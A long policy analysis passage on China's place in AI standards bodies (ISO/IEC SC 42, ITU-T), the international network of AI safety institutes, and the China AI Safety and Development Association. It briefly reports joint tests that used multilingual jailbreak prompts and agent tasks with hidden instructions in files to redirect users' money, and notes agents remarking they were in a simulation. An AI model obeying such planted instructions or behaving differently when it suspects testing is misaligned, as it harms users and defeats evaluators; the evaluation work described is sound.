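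The United States holds the more senior positions. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, runs SC 42's secretariat, which prepares agendas, circulates drafts and records decisions. ANSI also nominated SC 42's chair, whose term ISO lists as ending in 2027. It runs the secretariat of the parent committee, JTC 1, too (ANSI, *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology*). The board that manages ISO's technical work has named another ANSI nominee to chair JTC 1 from 2027 to 2029 (ISO, 2026).

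China has done better in some neighbouring fields. When the parent committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, Chinese experts chaired the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces and led groups on smart cities and drones, according to SESEC, which relied on a Chinese report of the meeting. China also persuaded the committee to set up a temporary group, with a Chinese convenor, on neuromorphic computing (chips loosely modelled on the brain). The committee renewed the group in 2026.

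The same meeting showed the limits of a chair's authority. Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of the brain-computer subcommittee's work, and its Chinese chair had to answer them. A separate group is now supposed to clarify what the subcommittee should cover.

### A Chinese-led document on control

Of the six published documents, ISO/IEC TS 8200 is the closest to AI safety concerns. It covers controllability, meaning that a person or another outside agent can intervene in what an AI system is doing. The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) describes TS 8200 as a basic framework of principles, characteristics and approaches for making automated AI systems controllable.

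The framework starts with the states a system can be in, such as running by itself, paused or under manual control. An operator needs to be able to observe the current state and know how the system moves between states. The document then covers handing over control, which takes time and attention and can go wrong, so designers have to plan for uncertainty during the transfer. They also need ways to check that all this works.

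For example, a self-driving car approaching roadworks it cannot handle has to alert the driver early enough for the driver to look up and take the wheel. The designers must decide whether the car or the driver is in control during those seconds, and what the car should do if the driver has fallen asleep. Testers then have to try the handover under realistic conditions.

Nothing in this scope is distinctively Chinese. The document is harder to apply to a large language model working through other software, because an operator may not be able to tell what "state" the model is in. It is also a weak safety commitment, since it offers a framework for designing control but does not limit what a developer may build. China could lead the drafting without letting any outsider examine a Chinese model.

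### Writing one text and planning another

A second Chinese-led project, ISO/IEC TS 25568, covers how to address the risks of generative AI. It was still in progress when the Chinese committee met in December 2025. The working group on trustworthy AI spent much of its time at that meeting on a proposal for a Chinese national standard on the same subject.

The main drafters of the national proposal came from Alibaba Cloud. They were also contributing to the international document and had borrowed its framework. But an Alibaba Cloud expert told the meeting that the international document's technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. The drafters expected to change so much that the result would not qualify as even a modified adoption of the international text.

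SESEC found that most of the Chinese experts strongly supported the proposal. Many wanted China to publish its version quickly, even before the international document was finished, to have early rules at home and gain a first-mover advantage. So while Chinese experts were leading the international text, some of them were preparing a different one for use in China.

This was a discussion among experts, not a government decision, and they may have had good technical or legal reasons. China regulates generative AI, including its output, in ways an international committee would not copy. Still, this is fairly clear evidence that a seat does not oblige its holder to adopt the standards. ISO and the IEC let members vote for a standard and then ignore it at home. By contrast, members of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC must adopt any European standard that passes and withdraw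 conflicting national standards.

The WTO duty to start from international texts is only a partial constraint, since borrowing the framework might be enough to satisfy it.

China sometimes adopts SC 42's work outright. By July 2025 the Chinese committee had adopted two important standards, on AI terminology and on AI management systems. It drew more selectively on a third, on risk management, for a Chinese standard published in October 2025. That standard took its description of the risk management process from the international text but added its own risk model, with risk levels and a method for calculating risk.

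China also has a large AI standards plan of its own, which grew from 280 standards in July 2025 to 344 in December, counting both published and forthcoming ones. An official at the December meeting described a move from an "open-loop" AI ecosystem, which relied on foreign chips, models and testing methods, to a "closed-loop" one in which China would supply all of these itself. China needs SC 42 mainly to influence which standards other countries use, including countries where Chinese firms want to sell, because it can regulate its own companies with domestic standards.

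China is not alone in wanting its own version of international standards. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, pointed to the European Union's difficulty in using international AI standards while implementing its AI Act. The centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) also noted that China's 2021 standards strategy aimed to align 85 percent of domestic standards with international ones. It is unclear whether China meant to change its own standards or to get international bodies to adopt Chinese ones.

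Anyone hoping to exchange a post in SC 42 for a safety commitment from China would need a separate agreement containing that commitment. A Chinese vote for a strict testing standard would be welcome, but it would not show that Chinese developers would run the tests.

### Counting posts and measuring influence

The centre's study also includes some of the fullest counts of Chinese posts in ISO and the IEC, drawn from more than two decades of annual reports and web pages. By its count, China held 21 ISO secretariats and convenorships in 1998 and 373 in 2023, the third-largest share of any country. China's IEC secretariats rose from 6 in 2012 to 15 in 2024, which placed it sixth, behind countries including Germany, with 38, and the United States, with 27.

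China was also a participating member of 763 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2024, more than any major Western power, and of 195 of the IEC's 216.

As a group, the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) still held 84 percent of ISO's leadership posts in 2023 and more than 90 percent of IEC secretariats. The researchers also found that China had fewer leadership posts than either its patents or its scientific and engineering articles would suggest, while several European countries had more. They acknowledged that patents and articles are imperfect measures of innovation, and that Chinese subsidies may have inflated the numbers.

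People who worry about Chinese influence can reasonably answer that the trend matters more than the current total. They also point to the tax credits and subsidies China has offered companies for sending experts and submitting proposals. But these incentives might reward quantity, which is a reason to distrust the counts. A company paid for each proposal will submit more of them, including bad ones, and a small group of well-prepared delegates can achieve more than a large group with nothing to contribute.

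The best test of influence would be to see whose proposals survive into the final text and how countries vote. ISO and the IEC do not publish enough information for outsiders to do this, so researchers have relied on asking participants. The US Congress ordered one such study, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology commissioned in 2021. American companies told the researchers that ISO and IEC rules and safeguards were largely robust. The study concluded that participants with Chinese state backing had become much more active but had gained very little effective influence.

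That finding describes the situation in 2022, and American companies may not notice every change a Chinese editor makes. It also covers emerging technologies in general, and AI could be different, particularly in a new working group where a few people know the subject well. Still, the evidence so far suggests that China's influence in ISO and the IEC has grown more slowly than the number of posts it holds.

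Nationality is itself an uncertain guide. The United States Studies Centre points out that an international company can pay employees in several countries to join those countries' delegations. ANSI nominated SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, so the post counts as American. But ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) lists Diab's employer as Futurewei Technologies, which Huawei set up as its American research subsidiary, so a count by employer might assign the post to China. Neither count shows how Diab has run the committee, and the rules require a chair to act in an international capacity and give the chair no vote.

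### The ITU

Governments and companies in ITU-T, the ITU's standards arm, submit proposals to study groups, which draft the standards. A finished draft follows one of two routes, depending on whether it has implications for policy or regulation.

Most technical drafts go through a quick approval process. Once the study group agrees that the text is ready, governments and member companies have four weeks to comment online. If nobody raises a substantive problem, the ITU approves the draft as a Recommendation. Otherwise, the draft may go through more editing or return to a study group meeting, where it fails if more than one government present opposes it.

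Drafts with implications for policy or regulation take longer. Governments have at least three months to reply to a consultation, and at least 70 percent of those replying must support taking the draft to a meeting for approval. The draft then passes only if no government at that meeting opposes it. So China, like the United States, can block one of these Recommendations by itself, which China cannot do to a standard in SC 42.

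The quick route favours countries and companies that submit many proposals, since silence counts as consent and other members have limited time to read them. This may partly explain why the American industry study treated ITU-T as an exception. Participants complained that its groups were receiving dozens of low-quality proposals and had weak procedures for handling them. Other research, which the United States Studies Centre also cites, found that Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to telecommunications standards in the ITU rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021, though contributions are not approved standards.

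Chinese companies' role in ITU standards drew public attention in December 2019, when the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Critics objected that the drafts went beyond technical matters into how police forces and employers might use the technology. They also worried that the standards would have the most effect in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, where governments often base policy on ITU Recommendations because they lack the staff to write their own. Chinese companies were already selling surveillance equipment in those regions.

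Supporters of the ITU could fairly reply that companies everywhere propose standards that suit their products, and that any government was free to comment. But that freedom offers little protection if few governments send people who understand the technology.

Methods for testing AI models could be the next subject of this kind. In July 2025 the Chinese committee said it would push for international adoption of its AI benchmarks, including ways to evaluate artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work). In December, China published three national standards on large models, one on testing methods. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs the committee's secretariat, called the series China's first national evaluation framework for such models. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop the first two standards.

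For 2026, the committee planned to extend its benchmarks for large models and computing power and to strengthen its ties with ITU-T and other organisations. China could bring its testing methods to the ITU without permission from the ten members of the International Network. An ITU Recommendation on testing would influence leading American developers less than the network's guidance would, but it might reach more governments.

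### Why Washington exempted standards work from export controls

The United States has also found it hard to keep Chinese companies at a distance in these bodies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which required American firms to get a licence before sending it many kinds of goods and technology. Standards meetings consist largely of engineers explaining technology to each other, so American companies could not be sure it was legal to speak when a Huawei engineer was in the room. Some held back, while Huawei, which was under no such restriction, continued to take part.

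In June 2020 the US Commerce Department began allowing American companies to share certain less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence in order to develop or revise a standard. Export controls still discouraged them from taking part in standards work with other Chinese companies on the department's Entity List, so in September 2022 it extended the exemption to every listed entity and added some software. It revised the exemption again in July 2024 for the same reason.

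The exemption left some uncertainty. In December 2024 the United States Studies Centre was still recommending that governments give their experts clearer instructions on what they could discuss about technologies with military uses.

Washington made this exemption for its own benefit, after finding that a control aimed at Huawei was weakening America's position in the groups where Huawei was strongest. The exemption would therefore make a poor inducement. The United States could threaten to withdraw it unless China made a safety commitment, but carrying out the threat would make American engineers, rather than Chinese ones, leave those groups.

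### What is left to offer

An offer to China in these bodies would have to involve leadership posts or support for particular projects. The new ISO and IEC rulebook sets out how SC 42 would fill the main posts.

| Post in SC 42 | Who puts a candidate forward | Who approves | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | The secretariat, currently ANSI | Two-thirds of the parent committee's participating members voting | Up to six years, with extensions to a maximum of nine |
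| Vice-chair | The chair and the committee manager | Two-thirds of the participating members voting | Up to three years, renewable to a maximum of nine |
| Convenor of a working group | Candidates answer an open call and need their national body's backing | SC 42; if there are several candidates, the one with most votes wins | Up to three years, renewable without limit |
| Secretariat | A national body that volunteers | The parent committee; if several volunteer, the boards that manage ISO's and the IEC's technical work | No fixed term |

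The chair is the most prominent of these. Diab has held it since SC 42 began in 2017, and the rules allow one person nine years at most, so another extension after 2027 looks unlikely. ISO's central office asks the secretariat for its plans 12 months before a term ends, so ANSI should start considering a successor around the end of 2026. The new rules encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries, so ANSI could nominate a Chinese expert and keep the secretariat. However, at least two-thirds of the parent committee's members who vote would have to agree, and American officials who want to keep their country's lead in AI standards would probably object.

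A vice-chair post would be easier to arrange. Under the new rules, a committee can have more than one vice-chair and must give each of them real responsibilities. A Chinese vice-chair could, for example, coordinate SC 42's work on testing. But a vice-chair cannot take over the chair's powers and has no guarantee of becoming chair later, so Beijing might not give up much for the post.

The US government cannot give China any of these posts. ANSI is independent of the government, and the national bodies of several American allies are independent of theirs. Officials could ask these bodies to back a Chinese candidate, but the bodies would have to agree, and the candidate would still have to win the vote. China could also enter its own candidate when a convenor's post comes up, as it has done before, and would then owe nobody anything. An American promise of support would be worth most where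 the vote was likely to be close.

Fixed terms would at least make the benefit easier to withdraw than WTO membership. If China broke its commitment, other countries could back someone else when a Chinese convenor's three years ended. But SC 42 would then be judging an engineer by their government's conduct, although its rules require convenors to set their nationality aside. Chinese experts could fairly complain, and so could many other members, who joined to write technical standards and had no part in the bargain.

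## The network of AI safety institutes and China's absence from it

The members of the International Network, unlike those of SC 42, can still offer China a seat. How much Beijing would give up for it depends partly on why China is outside the network. If China chose to stay out, it will value an invitation less than if it hoped for one and never got it.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

China attended the first of the meetings that led to the network, the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United Kingdom and the United States launched the first two AI safety institutes around the same time. Some people, reportedly including American officials, fiercely opposed inviting China, but it sent a delegation led by a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the Bletchley Declaration. DigiChina noted that the signatories resolved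 to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to develop a network of institutes. Chinese representatives attended, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments alongside companies such as Google and Amazon. But China was not a party to the Seoul Statement, which announced the network.

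The US Commerce Department held the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. Kenya became a founding member without having signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy, which had signed, took part only through the European Union. According to *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?*, an article by Elmgren and Guest from the week of the meeting, China was not invited. Two months earlier, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said officials were still working out which scientists might come, and some Chinese experts did join a few sessions as individuals.

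### Why China was not a member

China may have been absent because it had no national institute to send. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body in 2024, and Elmgren and Guest thought both were seeking promotion to the national level. The one in Beijing hosted Britain's institute for a meeting that October and shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI". Ministries and party bodies may also have been competing to run a national institute. In July 2024 Andrew Yao, probably the country's most respected computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly urged China to found an institute so that it could take part in the network.

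China's lack of an institute can't be the whole explanation for its absence, because Kenya and Australia had no institute either and the organisers invited both. The European Union sent its AI Office, which is mainly a regulator. The organisers could presumably have invited a Chinese state laboratory if they had wanted one. China has had a national counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), since February 2025, but it is still not a member of the network.

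The organisers may instead have wanted only like-minded governments. The lack of an invitation to China fits this, as do the objections before Bletchley and the Seoul Statement, whose signatories planned a network "among key partners". But the American government had held official talks with China on AI risk in May 2024, and Raimondo's remark suggests that her department was at least considering whether to include Chinese scientists.

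China's continued absence is weaker evidence of hostility than it looks, because the network has not added any members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., November 2026) still counts only the original ten. India is also outside the network, although members have tested models in Hindi and Telugu and planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. It is also unclear whether China has ever asked to join.

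A third explanation is that Beijing feared a public refusal. Elmgren and Guest point out how embarrassing it would have been for China to found an institute on a Western model to join a Western-led club, and then be turned away. They cite no Chinese document or official in support, so this is an educated guess about the leadership's thinking, but China's long wait to join the Missile Technology Control Regime makes it plausible.

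Finally, China may have kept its distance on purpose. Two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), by two scholars at Chinese universities, attributed China's absence from recent AI coalitions to its "intention to distance itself from the Global West-centric efforts to set global norms". It favored the United Nations as the main forum and a greater voice for developing countries. Yet it ended by arguing that "China must not be excluded from the critical area of establishing global AI norms."

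The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a country that meant to avoid a meeting has little reason to complain about missing it. Li and Li could reply that China wants to help set the norms but objects to a small Western-led group setting them. Their article appeared in the state-owned China Daily with a note that the views were their own, so it is useful evidence of how the grievance is expressed but not of what the government decided. China had also sent representatives to both summits, which were Western-led or close to it, and this counts against the claim that it was deliberately keeping its distance.

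The public record does not show which of these explanations is right, and all of them could be partly true. Chinese officials who were unsure whether China would be welcome would have had less reason to end the rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai, and the lack of a national institute would have made it easy for Washington to leave China off the list. To say more, a historian would need to know whom the Commerce Department approached before the meeting and what Beijing replied.

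The value of offering China membership depends on why it is absent. If Beijing wanted to join but feared rejection, a private assurance that it would be admitted might be valuable to it and easy for the members to give. If the members wanted only like-minded partners, they could credibly refuse China, but they would have to overcome their own objections before they could keep a promise to admit it. If Chinese leaders stayed away because they disliked the network's origins, they might accept a seat as a courtesy without committing to anything in return.

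### Testing models together

The network's founders set themselves four tasks in their mission statement: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. They qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". For example, members plan to share results from domestic tests of models, but each can withhold a result it considers inappropriate to share.

The institutes' most visible work has been three joint tests. The first, a pilot for the San Francisco launch, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on public benchmarks of school mathematics, reading and general knowledge. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, concluded that testing in several languages was feasible but that the institutes needed to align their methods.

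*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore's institute led in early 2025. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts tested whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would help with crimes, reveal private information, infringe copyright or ignore their rules in response to jailbreaks (prompts written to make them do so). Singapore ran the models and used a third model to judge whether each answer was acceptable. People from the institutes then judged the answers in the languages they knew, to check how far the automated judgments could be trusted.

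Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The automated judge's ratings differed from the human ones on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 10.6 percent in Mandarin and 18.9 percent in Japanese.

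In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and asked whether it would do for a DNA test. The model warned about legal and ethical problems but then explained what the test would need. The automated judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, while the human judge thought it still encouraged the user. The figures are rough because most come from a single run and only one or two people checked some of the languages. The members treated the exercise mainly as a way to learn how to test.

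No institute from China took part. Australia assessed the Mandarin answers and Canada the Cantonese ones. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which spoiled some of the questions. For example, one prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016.

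A Chinese institute could have judged the answers by the law and customs of the place where most speakers of the language live. But the members would then have had to agree on whose law to use in defining harmful answers, and Chinese rules on AI output cover political speech as well as crime and privacy.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, meaning models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led separate cybersecurity tests. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) adds that the Commission's AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests.

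To test for fraud and leaks, the evaluators gave two models 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages, including Mandarin. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller one passed 23 percent.

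These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because on some harmless tasks the evaluators also gave a failing mark to an agent that just couldn't use the tools. Both models are now old, but the problems with the method may last longer. The automated judges disagreed with human evaluators on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the human evaluators. A few times an agent remarked that it was in a simulation, which makes it harder to know how it would behave outside one.

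### Who does the work

Members that took part in these exercises had unequal influence. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published reports to see what each institute had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Several others ran some tests of their own, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the agent tests, and the lead institute ran them and supplied the scoring tools.

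China would enter with far more computing power and many more researchers than Kenya, and with leading models of its own. A role checking Mandarin answers to questions that others had chosen would probably disappoint it. If Chinese evaluators instead led an exercise, the other members would use Chinese tasks and scoring rules, and some governments would object to that more than to Chinese membership. An offer that mentioned only "membership" would not specify China's role, and the two sides might find after the deal that they had meant different things.

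There may also be fewer joint testing exercises to join. The United States did not take part in the third, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after it.

### From safety to measurement

When the members met in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the network's name and added "measurement", after several of the institutes had made a similar change. The new name reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

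The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator at the same time. It had invited China to Bletchley despite opposition, so it might be more willing than the United States to sponsor Chinese membership. But the UK government described the role as helping to shape scientific work on measurement and did not mention any power to admit members.

In San Diego the members also agreed on eight points about how to evaluate AI, which AISI published the following February. Evaluators should have a clear purpose and a method that others can repeat, and should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should check their results for mistakes, for instance by reading transcripts, and describe each evaluation separately. They should also estimate how uncertain their results are, take account of different languages and cultures, and explain the main findings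 in terms non-specialists can follow.

A careful Chinese laboratory would probably agree with all of this and may already do much of it. The members found five questions harder and left them open: how flexible a reporting template should be, whether an evaluator should always begin with a theory of how a model's ability could lead to harm, what to test first when money and time are short, how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it, and how much to publish.

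Three institutes had written papers on these questions by July 2026, when the network met in Seoul alongside a large machine learning conference. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole products. The French institute advised evaluators with few resources to identify the decision a test would inform, then start with light tests to see whether a closer look was worthwhile. Canada's institute argued for openness but recommended withholding some details, such as test questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and successful jailbreaking methods. Those details are a fair guide to what a member might learn that an outsider could not. AISI says the network will focus particularly on agents in its next guidance.

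### What a seat would add

| Part of the network's work | What China can get from outside | What it might get as a member |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and guidance | The published text | A say in the drafts, and notice of what is coming |
| Joint tests | The reports, and many of the prompts and tools | A part in choosing the tasks, and perhaps in running the models |
| Members' own test results | Whatever the institutes publish | Further results, if a member decides to share them |
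| Meetings | Occasional invitations to individual experts | A regular place for a Chinese institution |

Nothing in this table is a legal right. The network makes no binding rules, so China could not use a seat to stop the United States or Europe from regulating Chinese models. The members have published no voting rules, so it is unclear whether China could block guidance it disliked. Membership also does not give access to other countries' unreleased models. Anyone could download the two models used in the language tests.

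Recognition is harder to get than guidance without joining the network. A Chinese institution with a regular place in it would be the equal of the American and British institutes, whose countries helped found the network. That status could matter more than the guidance to a government that resents rules made in its absence.

The network's turn towards measurement makes it easier, in one respect, to offer China a seat. Governments that disagree about how to regulate AI, or what a model should be allowed to say, can still agree that a test report should include an estimate of uncertainty. Members could also invite China to a single exercise on an uncontroversial subject and see how it went.

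Chinese membership has not become politically easier, at least in Washington. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States participates partly to "counter authoritarian influence". An administration that justifies its own membership that way would find it awkward to sponsor China's. It does talk to Beijing about AI risk, but the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September, reported in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), are both bilateral.

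The narrower focus probably also makes the seat less valuable to China, since most of what the network now produces is advice that anyone can read. The seat would become more valuable if governments began to rely on the network's methods, for example by limiting what models may do and using an agreed test to check compliance. Beijing would then care a great deal about how the members designed the test. But the members would also need Chinese evaluators involved early, because Beijing is unlikely to accept a failing result from a test it had no part in designing. Withholding the seat until China made a safety commitment would therefore delay some of the work needed to verify that commitment.

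## The China AI Safety and Development Association as evidence of what Beijing wants

On 11 February 2025, less than three months after the safety-institute network first met in San Francisco, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched CnAISDA in Paris and called it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. China now had a body it could send to the network's meetings. It is hard to judge from official speeches whether Beijing would make concessions for a seat. The kind of body Beijing built, and how it then used that body, may be better evidence.

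### Eight institutions and an address at Tsinghua

The fullest study of CnAISDA is by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. CnAISDA, they found, is a coalition of existing institutions and not a new agency. Its eight founders are:

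- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

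CCID is unlike the other members. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industrial development interests among members who mostly worry about safety.

Tsinghua University is the centre of the coalition. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there, as are the three people most closely associated with it. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Xue Lan runs the university's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, did not appear on CnAISDA's website in 2025 but introduced it to foreign readers in a newspaper article.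 All three already knew senior officials and foreign experts, so CnAISDA gave them a shared title more than new access.

CnAISDA's tie to the government is unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, but no official confirmed this in public until July 2025, according to the *Special Edition* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The official who confirmed it, Huo Fupeng, heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. Even with this support, CnAISDA has no known power to inspect a model or give orders to a developer.

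The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues think the difference may reflect an effort to stress safety abroad and development at home. This is plausible, but Xue's institute used both orders in its own English-language account of the launch, Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and DigiChina points out that balancing security with development is one of Xi's core messages, so almost any Chinese body in this field would have both words in its name.

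Resources are a better guide. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests models itself. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA. Several of its members tested models, but CnAISDA did not. Its website was only in English, which would be a strange choice for a body meant to supervise Chinese developers. The same three researchers found no change that autumn, when they wrote AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

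The comparison is a little unfair to China, because Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

### From rival bids to Paris

Chinese experts began to discuss a national institute openly at BAAI's conference in June 2024, after the physicist Max Tegmark, who works in the United States, raised AI safety on a panel. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. It did not specify which risks the system would cover or promise an institute.

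Several groups then competed for the role, including the new local bodies in Beijing and Shanghai. Websites also appeared that purported to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who led the Beijing body, had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed an audience at the United Nations a slide with the name that CnAISDA later used in Chinese.

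Neither local body became a founding member, although Zeng's employer, the Institute of Automation, did. A coalition spared the government from choosing one institution over the others. It also let each institution keep its own identity and work, which must have made agreement easier.

The founders held the launch beside the Paris AI Action Summit, in front of a largely foreign group of experts. Xue told them that CnAISDA would represent China in dialogue with safety institutes around the world. The organisers also presented a document with six proposals:

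1. The United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance, while safety institutes lead discussion of shared risks and good practice. Countries should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.
2. Governments should cooperate against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.
3. Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.
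4. Researchers, companies and governments should share more information about safety standards and regulation.
5. Governments should support international research on safeguards and set up expert panels to assess global risks.
6. Countries that lead in AI should help others with infrastructure and safety testing.

The third proposal, for warning thresholds, comes closest to a commitment that a foreign government might want. A warning threshold is a level of ability at which someone has to act before a model becomes more dangerous. For example, if a model could guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, its developer might have to add safeguards or delay release. A working threshold needs a test, a passing mark and a consequence, and the document contains none of these. The Chinese version has no word for "thresholds" and calls only for early warnings about such systems.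 The difference may be due to loose translation, but the wording given to foreign readers is firmer than the Chinese.

None of the six proposals commits a Chinese developer to anything. The founders did not ask to join the International Network, and the published text does not name it.

### How much a cheap signal reveals

A costly signal is an action that reveals someone's intentions because anyone with different intentions would lose too much by taking it. A manufacturer that guarantees a washing machine for ten years will lose money if its machines often break. The guarantee is therefore better evidence of quality than an advertisement, which costs the same whether or not the machine is good.

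China may have built CnAISDA to gain membership in the international network of AI safety institutes. The launch came soon after other countries' institutes had formed the network, and DigiChina took it as a sign that China still wanted a seat at the table. If so, Beijing values membership, and the network can offer it as an inducement.

The other interpretation is that China wanted representation but was unwilling to give up much for it. CnAISDA required no new agency and placed no restrictions on companies. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that CnAISDA let China do so without binding rules that might hold back its developers.

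The founding of CnAISDA reveals little by itself about how much Beijing wants a seat, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Beijing used resources worth 1 point to found it, and officials saw a one-in-five chance that it would lead to a seat. If they wanted only the seat, they must have valued it at 5 points or more to justify the resources. But CnAISDA was useful without a seat, since it gave Chinese experts a title at summits and foreign visitors someone to call. If officials valued those benefits at 1 point, they had reason to support it even if they put no value on a seat.

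What happened after the launch is more informative, because the two interpretations lead to different predictions.

| | If China built CnAISDA to gain membership | If China wanted representation at little cost |
|---|---|---|
| The International Network | Officials ask to join, or look for a member to sponsor them | Officials welcome dialogue in general and make no particular request |
| Staff and budget | CnAISDA acquires enough of both to do its share of joint tests | The work stays with the founding institutions |
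| Developers | CnAISDA gains access to Chinese models | Companies make voluntary promises |
| Foreign partners | Joint projects with members' institutes | Conferences and visits |

### The record since July 2025

CnAISDA's first major event after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the first of the conference's flagship sessions to focus on safety. The head of CAICT warned that people could misuse advanced AI in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The warning is notable because CAICT advises the government and helps write standards.

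The session also produced a new version of voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had signed the original in December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety.

The new version did not change the first five commitments. It broadened the sixth, on frontier risks, but dropped references to agents and robots and did not define the risks companies should prevent. The only new commitment was to take part in international dialogue on AI safety, which a company can meet by sending someone to a conference. Concordia AI counted five new signatories, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

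More substantial work came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of CnAISDA's founders. With Concordia AI, it published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, with red lines and early warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, among other dangers. These are much closer to real warning thresholds than anything in the Paris document. Researchers then tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against these red lines and indicators using Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. The British institute is a leading member of the network, but the researchers did not need membership to use its software. The framework is only a guideline, and other Chinese developers are free to ignore it.

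Domestic testing has also grown, mostly outside CnAISDA. CAICT invited companies to register for a first batch of safety assessments in 2026, according to the newsletter ChinAI. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a national safety benchmark covering 31 risks, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Neither that centre nor the standards committee TC260 is among CnAISDA's eight founders. China's internet regulator guided TC260's non-binding AI safety framework, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) regarded as a possible preview of technical standards and regulation. The framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

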